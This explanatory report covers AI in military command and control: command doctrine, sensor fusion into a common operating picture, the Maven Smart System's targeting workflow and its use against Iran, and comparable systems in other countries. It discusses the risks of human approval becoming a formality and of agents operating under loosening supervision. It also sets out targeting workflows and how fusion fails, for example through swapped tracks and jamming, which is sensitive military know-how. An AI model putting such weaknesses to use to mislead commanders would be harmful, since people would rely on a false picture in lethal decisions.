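# AI in Military Command and Control: Human-Machine Communication and the Common Operating Picture

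## Command, control and the common operating picture

Command and control is a military commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to carry out a mission. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a briefing for the US Congress, describes it more plainly as how the Defense Department makes operational decisions. Commanders rarely see directly what they are deciding about, so they rely on reports from radars, aircraft, satellites and patrols. Staff sort the reports and draw up options, the commander picks one, and orders go back down. Computers have been part of this process since the 1950s. Newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to merge and summarise the reports, propose actions and pass on instructions, so at several points a person now learns about the battle from a machine or tells a machine what to do about it.

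### Two jobs in one phrase

Command and control are usually mentioned together, but they mean different things. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) defines command as the authority and responsibility to lead an organisation to accomplish a mission, and control as the authority to employ forces to that end. *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) distinguishes them by function, which is more useful for thinking about machines. Command sets the purpose and the starting conditions (roles, resources and rules). Control checks whether the operation is on track and adjusts it within the limits set by command. Once an operation is under way, nearly every adjustment counts as control, except a change of purpose, which belongs to command.

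Alberts and Hayes use a heated room as their example. Somebody picks a temperature, which is command. A thermostat then turns the heater on below one reading and off above another, which is control. This is easy to automate because the sensor measures exactly what the person asked for. Alberts and Hayes then change the goal from temperature to the comfort of the people in the room. No instrument measures comfort, so one has to infer it from humidity and air movement, or from sweating and chattering teeth, or else ask. The example is a fair guide to which military tasks software can take over easily. Keeping an aircraft at 20,000 feet is like keeping a room at a set temperature, while keeping a strait open without starting a war is more like keeping the people in the room comfortable.

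Commanders express goals of that second sort in a commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, meant to guide subordinates when the plan fails. The US definition that Alberts and Hayes quote makes a statement of acceptable risk optional. They object that intent is meaningless without a position on risk, which can go unstated only when the situation is normal and shared training and doctrine supply it. An officer can infer an unstated position from years of service, but software can do so only to the extent that someone wrote the limits down or its training data happened to contain them.

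### From a report to an order

A headquarters staff's job is to turn the first kind of message into the second. The U.S. Air Force divides this work into overlapping activities of planning, preparing, executing and assessing, while the commander repeats a smaller cycle of understanding, visualising, deciding and directing.

Suppose a radar operator reports an unknown vessel. A watch officer checks whether an earlier report already covers it, and intelligence staff compare it with what they know of the enemy's ships and habits. They are trying to explain what is happening, and *Command and Control*, a U.S. Marine Corps doctrine manual, says people do this by using judgment and intuition to fill gaps in the data. Planners then draft courses of action for the commander to choose or reject, and other staff check fuel, airspace and the rules on the use of force. After the commander chooses, the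 staff write the order and subordinates explain it back to show they have understood. Once units move, assessors ask whether the units are doing their tasks, whether the tasks are having the intended effect, and whether the right things are being measured.

Someone condenses the information at every hand-over. Forty reports become a few symbols on a map, the symbols become a paragraph, and the paragraph becomes a slide in the commander's morning briefing. A good staff officer knows what the slide left out, but the commander may not.

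The work also follows a timetable, called the battle rhythm, which sets when each board and working group meets. For *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, a study by the research institute RAND, Lingel, Hagen and colleagues (2020) visited air operations centres and interviewed their staff. A full planning cycle for US air operations then took 72 hours. Staff relied on meetings of specialists, Microsoft Office files, and networks that were unconnected because they carried different levels of secrecy. The researchers considered a 72-hour cycle out of step with the digital world. That criticism is understandable, but three days of meetings also give people time to notice errors in a report.

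### Four partial views, one picture

The common operating picture is a display that several headquarters use at once to see where forces are, who they are and what they are doing.

A small warship leaves an enemy harbour at night with its identification beacon off. A friendly task group must pass through a nearby strait in the morning. At 02:00 a satellite image of the harbour shows an empty berth where a minelayer had been, so the warship is probably that minelayer, but its position is unknown. At 03:10 a friendly ship's radar detects a contact 36 nautical miles from the strait, heading for it at 12 knots, but cannot identify it. At 03:20 a patrol aircraft's infrared camera shows a hull about sixty metres long with something bulky on the after deck, but the aircraft then has to leave to refuel. Meanwhile, a cyber unit with access to the port's computers has found an order to load forty mines,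 but the order doesn't specify which ship.

The four reports together support the conclusion that a minelayer with forty mines will reach the strait at about ten past six, although no one person in this story knows this. Combining the reports into one estimate is called data fusion. It produces a track, which is the record a system keeps of one detected object's position, movement and supposed identity. The track appears as a symbol on the display, so the task group, the air headquarters and the joint headquarters above them can discuss what to do rather than where the ship is.

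All of this assumes that the four reports concern the same vessel. If the radar contact was a trawler, the picture now shows a minelayer where there is none, and the real minelayer is somewhere else, unmarked. Every headquarters that uses the picture has the same error. Before there was a common picture, two staffs with separate plots might have disagreed.

Whether everyone using a common operating picture (COP) must see the same display has long been disputed. The Pentagon's definition in 2003 called for "a single identical display" shared by more than one command. Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003) reported on an early push towards pictures that users would define for themselves, on the reasoning that people understand more when they look at different things and compare notes than when they all look at the same screen. Sõnaveeb, the Estonian dictionary portal, includes both versions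 in its military terms under *COP*, describing an identical display and a picture tailored to the user from common data. The difference matters more once software does the tailoring. Two commanders using tailored pictures can see different views of the same data while each believes the other sees the same view.

### Why five domains mean more reports and less time

The minelayer case already crosses several of what the military calls domains. *US Army Training and Doctrine Command updates Army capstone doctrine* (2022) lists five: land, air, sea, space and cyberspace. Multi-domain operations coordinate action across them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reproduces the Army's wording from a March 2025 field manual, which is about combining Army and joint capabilities to gain relative advantages. That wording is too general to show what a staff has to do. In practice,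 a staff might need to have a jammer blind a coastal radar during the few minutes when a satellite can guide a missile from a ship.

With two domains, staffs must coordinate across one boundary; with five, they must coordinate across ten, one for each pair of domains. The number of reports also grows with the number of domains. If, hypothetically, each of five domains sent thirty reports an hour and each report took a minute to read, one officer would face two and a half hours of reading every hour. More officers can share the reading, but they then have to brief each other.

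The time shrinks because a combined action has to fit its shortest window. A satellite passes in minutes, and access to an enemy network can vanish when an administrator changes a password, so a plan that depends on both cannot wait for a scheduled board meeting. Lingel and colleagues expected the balance to move from deliberate planning, done days ahead, to dynamic planning, done as events unfold. They argued that the extra data and complexity would require new tools, including AI. They also listed each domain's separate procedures, battle rhythm and lines of authority as obstacles that no tool removes by itself.

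Alberts and Hayes measure a force's "information position" by how far it meets the force's own information requirements, so receiving more reports does not by itself make a force better informed. A terrorist group can be well placed with very little information if that is all it needs. A coalition with sophisticated weapons and an insurgency to fight needs so much more that it can be badly placed even with a mass of data.

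An enemy will also interfere with the reports. In *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, Galey (2026), a serving US Air Force officer, writes that after three decades of operating mostly unhindered, the United States faces adversaries who set out to disrupt its information, communications and decision-making instead of contesting its forces in a single domain. Critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's 2025 primer complain that nearly every multi-domain concept assumes the links between units will hold in combat. The Army replied that its wargames against major powers already assume broken and intermittent links, and that it does not rely on technology alone to cope. The reply is evidence that the Army has considered the problem, but not that the concept works when the links fail.

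Even with good links, software needs data in a form it can use. RAND's *Developing a Concept of Operations for Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021) stresses the need to tag, store and move data so that programs can find them. It also warns that AI successes in games will not carry over easily to some command tasks, where information is incomplete, data are poor and an adversary interferes.

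### The decision loop and its limits

The best-known account of military decision-making comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. In Boyd's loop, a commander observes, orients, decides and acts, then observes the results and repeats the cycle. Orienting means interpreting the observations using experience and context. The side that completes the loop faster gains an advantage because its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. In US Air Force doctrine, the purpose of any decision cycle is to make decisions "with advantageous speed".

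The loop is an incomplete guide to where AI might help. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that it follows a single decision-maker through a sequence. It omits the limits of that person's authority, the dealings between higher and lower headquarters, and the paths that information takes among them. NATO's later cycle, which splits the work into collecting, decision-making and effecting around a connecting function, locates the steps more precisely but has the same omissions. In the minelayer case, the task group's commander might go round the loop in five minutes and then wait an hour for permission to fire. Faster fusion would not shorten that wait. Saving time on the orienting step can also do harm, since a staff that reaches the wrong conclusion sooner has more time to act on it.

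### Who decides, who talks to whom, who knows what

Alberts and Hayes offer a better map for organisations. They place any way of running command and control along three dimensions:

- the allocation of decision rights, or who decides what;
- the patterns of interaction, or who communicates with whom and how;
- the distribution of information, or who knows what.

Alberts and Hayes draw decision rights, who talks to whom, and who knows what as the three axes of a cube, but admit that the cube is misleading because the axes are not independent. Decision rights shape who talks to whom, and the two together largely determine who knows what. Influence can also run the other way. When a unit drives into an ambush, its commander reacts without asking headquarters for a new plan and reports only afterwards, which changes who decides. This is also why Alberts and Hayes give more weight to where an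 organisation actually operates in the cube than to its official chart.

Because practice can differ from the organisation chart, AI can change command and control unnoticed. Richard and colleagues argue that AI agents (software that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools) shift all three dimensions at once, often without anyone having decided to reorganise. An agent that picks which sensors to query has a kind of decision right, because its choice limits what the commander can reason about. An agent that relays messages between staffs changes who talks to whom, and one that keeps a memory from watch to watch changes who knows what. The authors mostly infer this from how agents work, since there is little evidence yet from fielded systems, but it is hard to see how the point about sensors could be wrong.

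### Which functions a machine can take over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted the functions that automation can perform into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. For the minelayer, acquiring information would mean pointing the aircraft's camera, and analysing it would mean linking four reports to one track. Choosing an action would mean deciding between a warning, a boarding party and a missile, and carrying it out would mean issuing the warning, sending the party or firing the missile. Designers can automate each function to a different extent, so a headquarters has no single level of automation. The researchers add that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can create new demands for coordination. For example, an officer who once plotted contacts by hand now has to judge a plot that software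 made.

The four functions also help to distinguish decision-support systems from autonomous weapons, which public debate tends to conflate. A decision-support system informs or recommends, and formally leaves the decision to a person. Maven, the US military's AI software for intelligence and targeting, is one example. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human decision, so it covers choosing and acting as well. In an intermediate arrangement, which Lingel and colleagues call "on the loop", the process runs by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it, so doing nothing amounts to consent. Even with decision support, automation bias can make the person's decision little more than a formality, because people tend to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem when the machine raises no alert.

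The software in all these roles can be a fixed program, a language model or an AI agent. A fixed program follows rules that a programmer wrote, such as sounding an alarm if an unidentified contact comes within ten miles. The same input gives the same output, and a tester can read the rule. A language model is a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Given forty reports, it will produce a summary that follows no rule anyone wrote, and it may produce a slightly different one if asked again. An AI agent puts such a model inside what Richard and colleagues call scaffolding: a memory, a set of tools, and a control loop that calls the model repeatedly until it reaches the goal. Each step's output becomes the next step's input, so small variations can build up. The researchers treat the deployed system as the agents together with their operators and the organisation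 around them.

In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains the common picture for a group of ships. It decides which gaps matter, queries whichever radar, aircraft or allied network seems most likely to fill them, and keeps its memory when the watch changes, so the incoming officers inherit a picture they did not see being built. In June 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options.

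In such a headquarters, the software presents people with symbols on a display, summaries, alerts and ranked lists of options, along with any indication of how certain its outputs are. People give the software goals, limits, questions, corrections and the commander's intent, usually in ordinary language that it then has to turn into steps.

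## The AI systems now used in command

The US military's flagship AI software for command and control is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. In September 2026, a Pentagon official put its users at over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Most of the public evidence on AI in command is about Maven, and much of it comes from officials who bought the system or from the company that sells it. Their speeches do not always distinguish software that units use in combat from prototypes and newly signed contracts, so claims about these systems need to include a date and whether the software was in use, in testing or only under contract.

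### From drone video to command software

Maven began as an attempt to get through a backlog of video. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded far more footage than analysts could watch, and some of it went entirely unseen, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set up a team of six called Project Maven. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described its job as fielding the first operational deep learning in US defence intelligence. (Deep learning trains neural networks on large numbers of examples.)

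Scattered records were an older problem. According to Lawfare, American intelligence staff once kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew the links between people in PowerPoint. In 2011 Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who later led Project Maven, helped bring Palantir's data platform to Afghanistan. Combining records from different sources on the platform was enough, without AI, to show that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

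The two efforts came together after 2018, when Google left Project Maven because its employees objected to military work, and Palantir became the main partner. Project Maven still covers other work, including the models that recognise objects in images. The Smart System, which most people call Maven, is the map-based platform that displays the models' results alongside other information.

Of the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished, the 2017 version performed part of one: it helped to analyse images by labelling objects in them. The current version also helps to choose an action and passes on the order. CSIS describes the sequence from the Pentagon's public demonstrations:

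1. A computer-vision model finds a likely target in live drone or satellite video and draws a yellow box around it.
2. An analyst checks the label.
3. The user selects the target, and the software proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons that could strike it, comparing time, distance and fuel.
4. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the effect through the same sensor feeds.

A demonstration runs smoothly, with good data and a target nobody disputes. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour or judgment, but most of the evidence it gives is about speed.

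Before Maven, staff did all this across "eight or nine systems", according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in March 2026. In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) put the number at "six, eight, ten". Cukor has said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, though this sounds more like a figure of speech than a measurement. The Army writes in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* that Maven is meant to automate tasks staff formerly did in one of the older systems, the Command Post Computing Environment, which is the Army's existing software for headquarters.

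Maven is also now used for much more than targeting. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The platform now takes in troop records, logistics and supply data as well as drone video, and Croxton describes staff using it for readiness and budgets. Using one system for all this greatly reduces copying between screens, but it also removes some accidental cross-checks, because a clerk who retyped a position from one system into another sometimes noticed that it was wrong.

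### Twenty people against two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. An assessment that CSIS quotes found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in US military history, according to the assessment.

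This comparison is evidence about staffing. "Performance" seems most likely to mean the number of targets handled in a given time. If so, a very small team kept pace with a very large one in an exercise. The comparison did not measure how many of the targets were correct, how much the strikes would have harmed civilians, or how the team would have managed with jammed communications. It also doesn't separate Maven's effect from other changes over twenty years, including better sensors and networks. The two headcounts may also cover different groups. The 20 are the people in the cell, whereas the wording for 2003 suggests a wider supporting staff, and nobody seems to have counted the engineers who keep Maven's data feeds running.

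CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since then. This is plausible, but what CSIS calls the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity still comes from the 2023–24 exercises.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States began Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the military used Maven, and its account is based largely on a talk Stanley gave at a Palantir conference on 12 March. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into a common operating picture. It identified the friendly unit best placed to hit each target and generated courses of action that covered the direction of attack and the munitions.

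A language model also let users ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the software rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,500 air defence targets. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. At that rate, a headquarters would have needed many reviewers to spend half an hour on each target. The time actually spent on a particular target can't be calculated from the rate, because many officers work in parallel and may have prepared some targets before the war.

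CSIS counts more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. The number of targets a military can strike in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range, and CSIS does not separate Maven's contribution from theirs. Stanley said only that Maven "helped". Officials say that human officers reviewed every target, but critics quoted by Klare fear that such approval can become a formality. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike on a school in Minab on the first day.

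### Which language models Maven uses now

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks, and Claude powered Maven's language functions into early 2026. Many descriptions of Maven still include Claude and are out of date. During contract talks, Anthropic insisted on restrictions against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which obliges Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work.

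The Marine Corps was among the first to act. Its official in charge of the work said on 20 March 2026 that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, as Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", along with about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified systems. His remarks, in Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, are also the best public evidence that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok have replaced Claude in Maven.

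An appeals court upheld the blacklisting later that month, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether (Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon had aimed to remove them by the end of August but ran late because Claude was part of so many systems, according to a Korean summary of the BBC's story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026).

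Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending the switch during a lawsuit, and user preference doesn't measure accuracy. The switch also makes older performance claims harder to apply. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* and repeated by CSIS, said that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If that was ever accurate, it was about a different model from the ones in Maven today. An officer who had learned where Claude's summaries tended to go wrong would have to learn this again for the new models.

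Much staff work happens outside Maven, on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models on unclassified networks. In September 2026, Vincent found divided opinions about the platform. One official refused to look at any staff product that had not been through AI at least once. Another complained of being unable to build agents and said a job that took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account took four hours on government systems. Yet in July the Pentagon's AI office was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents, so access probably varies widely between units.

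### How far Maven has spread

A 2024 contract extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A combatant command is a top-level US headquarters responsible for a region or a function such as transport. By March 2026 every combatant command had Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a permanent line in the budget.

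The number of Maven users has grown quickly. CSIS gives more than 20,000 for May 2025 and cites Palantir's claim that the total has doubled every six months for over two years. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, gave about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for September, and linked the rise to the war with Iran. The war may explain less of the growth than Mazol implied, because doubling every six months from 20,000 would give about 50,000 in January and 127,000 in September. On these rough figures, Maven was growing about as fast before the war as during it. The totals also don't separate people who use Maven heavily from those who opened an account and stopped using it.

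The Marine Corps made the broadest recent expansion of access to Maven. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that new licences took effect on 1 October 2026 and entitle personnel at every level of the covered commands to accounts on the networks they are cleared to use. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) likewise reports access for all commands and organisations in the service. But when the Marine Corps announced the change, it had not yet published its updated plan for using Maven.

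Another Marine Corps decision may change daily practice more, because it means units can hardly choose to work without Maven. They must now submit situation reports through an app housed in the system, according to *maven smart system*, DefenseScoop's page of collected coverage. In these routine reports, a unit tells its headquarters where it is and how it is doing.

Maven's models need computing power cleared for classified information, and a shortage of it limits their use on the front line. Mazol called the shortage one of the Pentagon's biggest challenges. In September 2026 the department was still asking Congress to fund secure data centres and discussing how to provide portable computing for troops in the field. A headquarters in Florida and a company of marines on an island may therefore get very different service from their Maven accounts.

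NATO has its own version, MSS NATO. The alliance's communications agency completed the purchase in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters for NATO's military operations. CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's current users. Poland is at an earlier stage. *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that the country signed a contract for the system in November 2026.

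The Pentagon has been spending this money without an adequate way to judge the results. Its 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network, to deliver what it calls combined joint all-domain command and control. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide that effort and had not specified concrete goals and tracked progress towards them.

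### Agents, prototypes and a space example

Maven already contains some AI agents. One of its tools, Agent Studio, provides interactive assistants that can access an organisation's own information. The Pentagon launched a more ambitious programme, Agent Network, in June 2026. It was one of seven priority projects in the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, according to 3DTested's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Agent Network is meant to give US commanders new target options within seconds, but there is no public record yet of a commander using it in combat. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) also reports continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

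Army Cyber Command's agents are further along, though their work is narrower. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the command set up a task force of nearly a dozen people in April 2026 to build agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had mapped out an entire team of agents for protecting networks. The agents first practise in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage. People check their work and retrain them, then let them into the Army's part of the military network under tight limits that loosen over time.

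The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that none of the agents had strayed. This encouraging result covers only a few months of narrow tasks under close supervision, and the plan is to relax that supervision. A separate effort, Project Griffin, is meant to build a larger set of agents to defend Army networks. By 12 October, the Army had narrowed more than 100 submissions to two companies and was about to name them.

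The Army is also replacing the software that its divisions use to run a battle. The new system, Next Generation Command and Control, is meant to let artillery, intelligence and supply staff work from the same data instead of in separate programs. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by the defence company Anduril a contract of about $100 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. Lockheed Martin later led a second team for the 25th Infantry Division.

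An internal Army memo of September 2025 called the 4th Division's prototype "very high risk". According to the memo, the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. After the press obtained the memo in October, the Army replied that its security review had worked as intended and that it had already dealt with the weaknesses. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot. Early prototypes often have such faults, so the memo is weak evidence about the system today, but it shows what can go wrong when many programs share one body of data. If a system keeps no reliable record of what users do, nobody can find out who changed a hostile symbol to a friendly one, or whether the change was a mistake or the work of an intruder.

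The Air Force has so far mainly run trials of software that drafts courses of action. US Space Command has used a language model called SpaceBot, which its commander, General Stephen Whiting, described in 2025. Staff load it with information on threats and requirements, and planners question it in ordinary language. Space Command also has Maven because it is a combatant command.

### Ukraine and France

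Ukraine's Delta has been used in more continuous combat than any of these systems. It grew out of the work of Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteers who flew drones for the army, and the government formally approved it for military use in February 2023. Delta shows reports from drones, satellites, sensors and units on a shared map that a soldier can open on an ordinary laptop or tablet. Later additions include live drone video, drone flight planning and a secure messenger. In August 2025 the defence ministry announced that it had extended Delta throughout the defence forces.

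Much of Delta is conventional software without AI. The main exception is image recognition, which labels vehicles in the drone video. Around the start of 2025 the ministry said that its recognition platform, Avengers, was spotting up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. That figure counts detections, so a tank filmed by two drones on two different days may well be counted four times. Delta shows that a military can get a widely used common operating picture without first buying something as elaborate as Maven, at least when the users and programmers are fighting the same war and can talk every day.

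France wanted a system under national control, so in 2017 its defence procurement agency began work on Artemis.IA, a platform for storing and analysing very large amounts of military data, including images and text. In 2022 the agency chose Athea, a joint venture of the French companies Thales and Atos, to develop the full version and deploy it in stages. The platform mainly supports the analysis step by helping intelligence staff search and connect material. It is therefore closer to the Palantir software of 2011, with AI added, than to a system in which a user can order a strike.

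Israel's Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, served only the targeting step and offered no common picture.

### China's programmes and its view of Maven

The public record on China consists mostly of research papers, procurement notices and company announcements. In 2024 researchers with links to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions that they had built on an open language model from the American company Meta. The same year, scientists at the National Defence University's joint operations college reported an "AI commander", confined to the laboratory, that directs simulated forces in computer wargames.

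In October 2025 Reuters reported on military tenders that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The numbers are neat enough to raise some doubt, and the system could have been fast because its assessments were shallow. These sources show wide interest and active research, but they don't establish that Chinese headquarters use anything comparable to Maven. A secretive military could, however, have such a system without publishing anything about it.

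Chinese military writers study Maven. On 12 October 2026 the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, published an analysis by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin. The military's news site, 中国军网, carries it under the title *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, roughly "The US military uses the Maven system to drive its shift to intelligent systems". They argue that Maven has grown from an experimental tool into permanent infrastructure for joint command, and they describe a loop from sensing through decision and strike to assessment. Their account matches the American ones fairly closely.

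Zhang and Li's account of Maven in combat is less reliable. They write that it distinguished military from civilian targets very precisely during the US operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, in early 2026. CSIS found reports that Claude was used in that operation, but only through an unspecified Palantir system. Zhang and Li attribute part of their combat section to foreign media, so a Chinese officer reading it may be getting an exaggerated version of American publicity.

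Zhang and Li also list four weaknesses in Maven. Recognition becomes less accurate under heavy jamming, in cities and against camouflage. Storing secret data centrally creates a security risk. In intense fighting, the volume of output can overload a commander and make decisions worse. Allies' data laws hamper sharing across borders. An enemy can try to cause some of these problems by jamming, using camouflage or overloading the commander. Zhang and Li refer to tests and use of Maven but give no figures, so their list is better evidence of where a Chinese planner would look for an advantage than of how often Maven fails.

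The systems compare as follows. The dates matter, since several of these programmes have probably moved on.

| System | Domain | Function in command | User | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | All five | Combines reports, labels images, ranks strike options, passes on orders | All US combatant commands; Marine Corps at every level | Fielded; over 100,000 users (September 2026) |
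| MSS NATO | All five | Shared picture and analysis for allied headquarters | Allied Command Operations | Fielded; NATO bought it in March 2025 |
| Maven for Poland | Not specified | Decision support | Polish armed forces | Contract signed (November 2026) |
| Agent Network | Several | Agents propose target options | US commanders | Programme launched (June 2026) |
| Army Cyber Command's agents | Cyberspace | Analyse and protect networks | Army Cyber Command | Limited use under human checks (October 2026) |
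| Next Generation Command and Control | Mainly land | Shared data for a division's staff | 4th and 25th Infantry Divisions | Prototype (2025) |
| SpaceBot | Space | Answers planners' questions | US Space Command | In use (2025) |
| Delta | Land, air and sea | Shared picture, drone video and planning | Ukraine's defence forces | Fielded in combat; extended to the whole force (August 2025) |
| Artemis.IA | Several | Searches and analyses intelligence data | French armed forces | Staged deployment under a 2022 contract |
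| Chinese planning tools | Several | Assess scenarios, answer questions, direct simulated forces | Military and university researchers | Research and trials (2024–2025) |

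## How software fuses reports into one picture

Maven, MSS NATO and Delta all put reports from many sources on one map. Public accounts give few details of how these systems combine the reports, but the basic method is old and well documented in air defence, air traffic control and robotics. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), a paper on cars that share sensor data, lists the usual steps in order: align the tracks in time and space, group those of the same object, and combine each group into a single track. A military system also has to detect objects before these steps, and label and display them afterwards.

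| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar echoes, images, intercepted signals, text | A report with a time, a place and an expected error | False contacts, missed objects |
| Alignment | Reports with different clocks and reference points | Reports on one clock and one map | Late or misplaced reports |
| Association | Aligned reports and existing tracks | Groups of reports, ideally one group per object | Duplicate tracks, merged objects, swapped tracks |
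| Estimation | One group of reports | Position, speed and expected error | An expected error that is too small |
| Identification | Transponder replies, images, signals, behaviour | A label such as friendly, hostile or unknown | Wrong or missing labels |
| Display | Tracks and labels | Symbols on a map | Loss of source, age and alternatives |

### Detection and alignment

A radar receives echoes from waves and rain as well as from ships, so its software reports a contact only when an echo exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold finds smaller ships but also produces more false contacts. If a radar checked a million patches of sea on every sweep, and each patch had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the operator would get about one false contact per sweep. Trackers therefore usually wait for several detections before starting a track, which delays the track. Gertz (2002), who tested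 tracking software for air traffic control, put how long a tracker took to start a track and how many false alarms it produced in the same category.

Small mistakes in alignment can add nonexistent ships to the picture. The radar contact in the minelayer example dates from 03:10 and the aircraft's sighting from 03:20. At 12 knots the ship covers two nautical miles in that time, so the software has to move the radar position forward before comparing the two. If the aircraft's report takes twenty minutes to reach headquarters and the software files it under its time of arrival, the ship appears four nautical miles behind its real position. Keeping the original time avoids that error, but newer reports may already have updated the track, in which case the software must either recalculate it or discard the late report.

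Sensors can also have a constant error. A radar misaligned by one degree shows a ship 36 miles away about 0.6 miles to one side of its true position. More reports from the same radar do not correct this, because they are all off in the same direction.

### Deciding which reports concern the same object

Mistakes in association probably do the most damage, because every later step relies on the grouping. Association can also require a large search. Ten contacts from one sensor can be paired with ten from another in 3.6 million ways, and ten more from a third sensor raise the number to about 13 trillion. Software narrows the search by ignoring pairs that are too far apart, then looks for the grouping that fits best overall.

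*Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization* (2025) bases its search on the assumption that each sensor sends at most one track per object. This is usually reasonable, but if a radar splits one long ship into two tracks, a system built on this rule cannot merge them, and the commander sees two ships.

Duplicates are common wherever sensors overlap. Henrik Sommer of Systematic, which sells fusion software, complained in Defence Industry Europe of the "cluttered and confused picture" that results when nobody merges them. The US SIAP System Engineering Task Force's *Single Integrated Air Picture (SIAP) Attributes Version 2.0* (2003) measures duplication by dividing the number of tracks by the number of objects tracked. A perfect score is 1, and ten tracks on eight aircraft would score 1.25. It counts spurious tracks, which correspond to no object, separately.

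Swapped tracks are harder to notice because the number of symbols stays right. *Unsupervised LiDAR-Based Multi-UAV Detection and Tracking Under Extreme Sparsity* (2026) reports tests with pairs of small drones and a laser scanner. There were no swaps when the drones stayed more than five metres apart, but 10 to 12 when they kept crossing within three metres of each other. A method that spreads each detection across several possible tracks, instead of assigning it to one, cut the average number of swaps from 4.4 to 1.6 with almost no loss of overall tracking accuracy. The distances apply only to that scanner and those drones. On a coastal radar, ships several hundred metres apart might be close enough for their tracks to be swapped.

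A swap matters because the software files information about each object under its track number. The SIAP engineers warned that when a number changes, that information can change or disappear too. For example, if a patrol boat labeled "hostile" passes close to a fishing boat and the two tracks swap, the label moves to the fishing boat.

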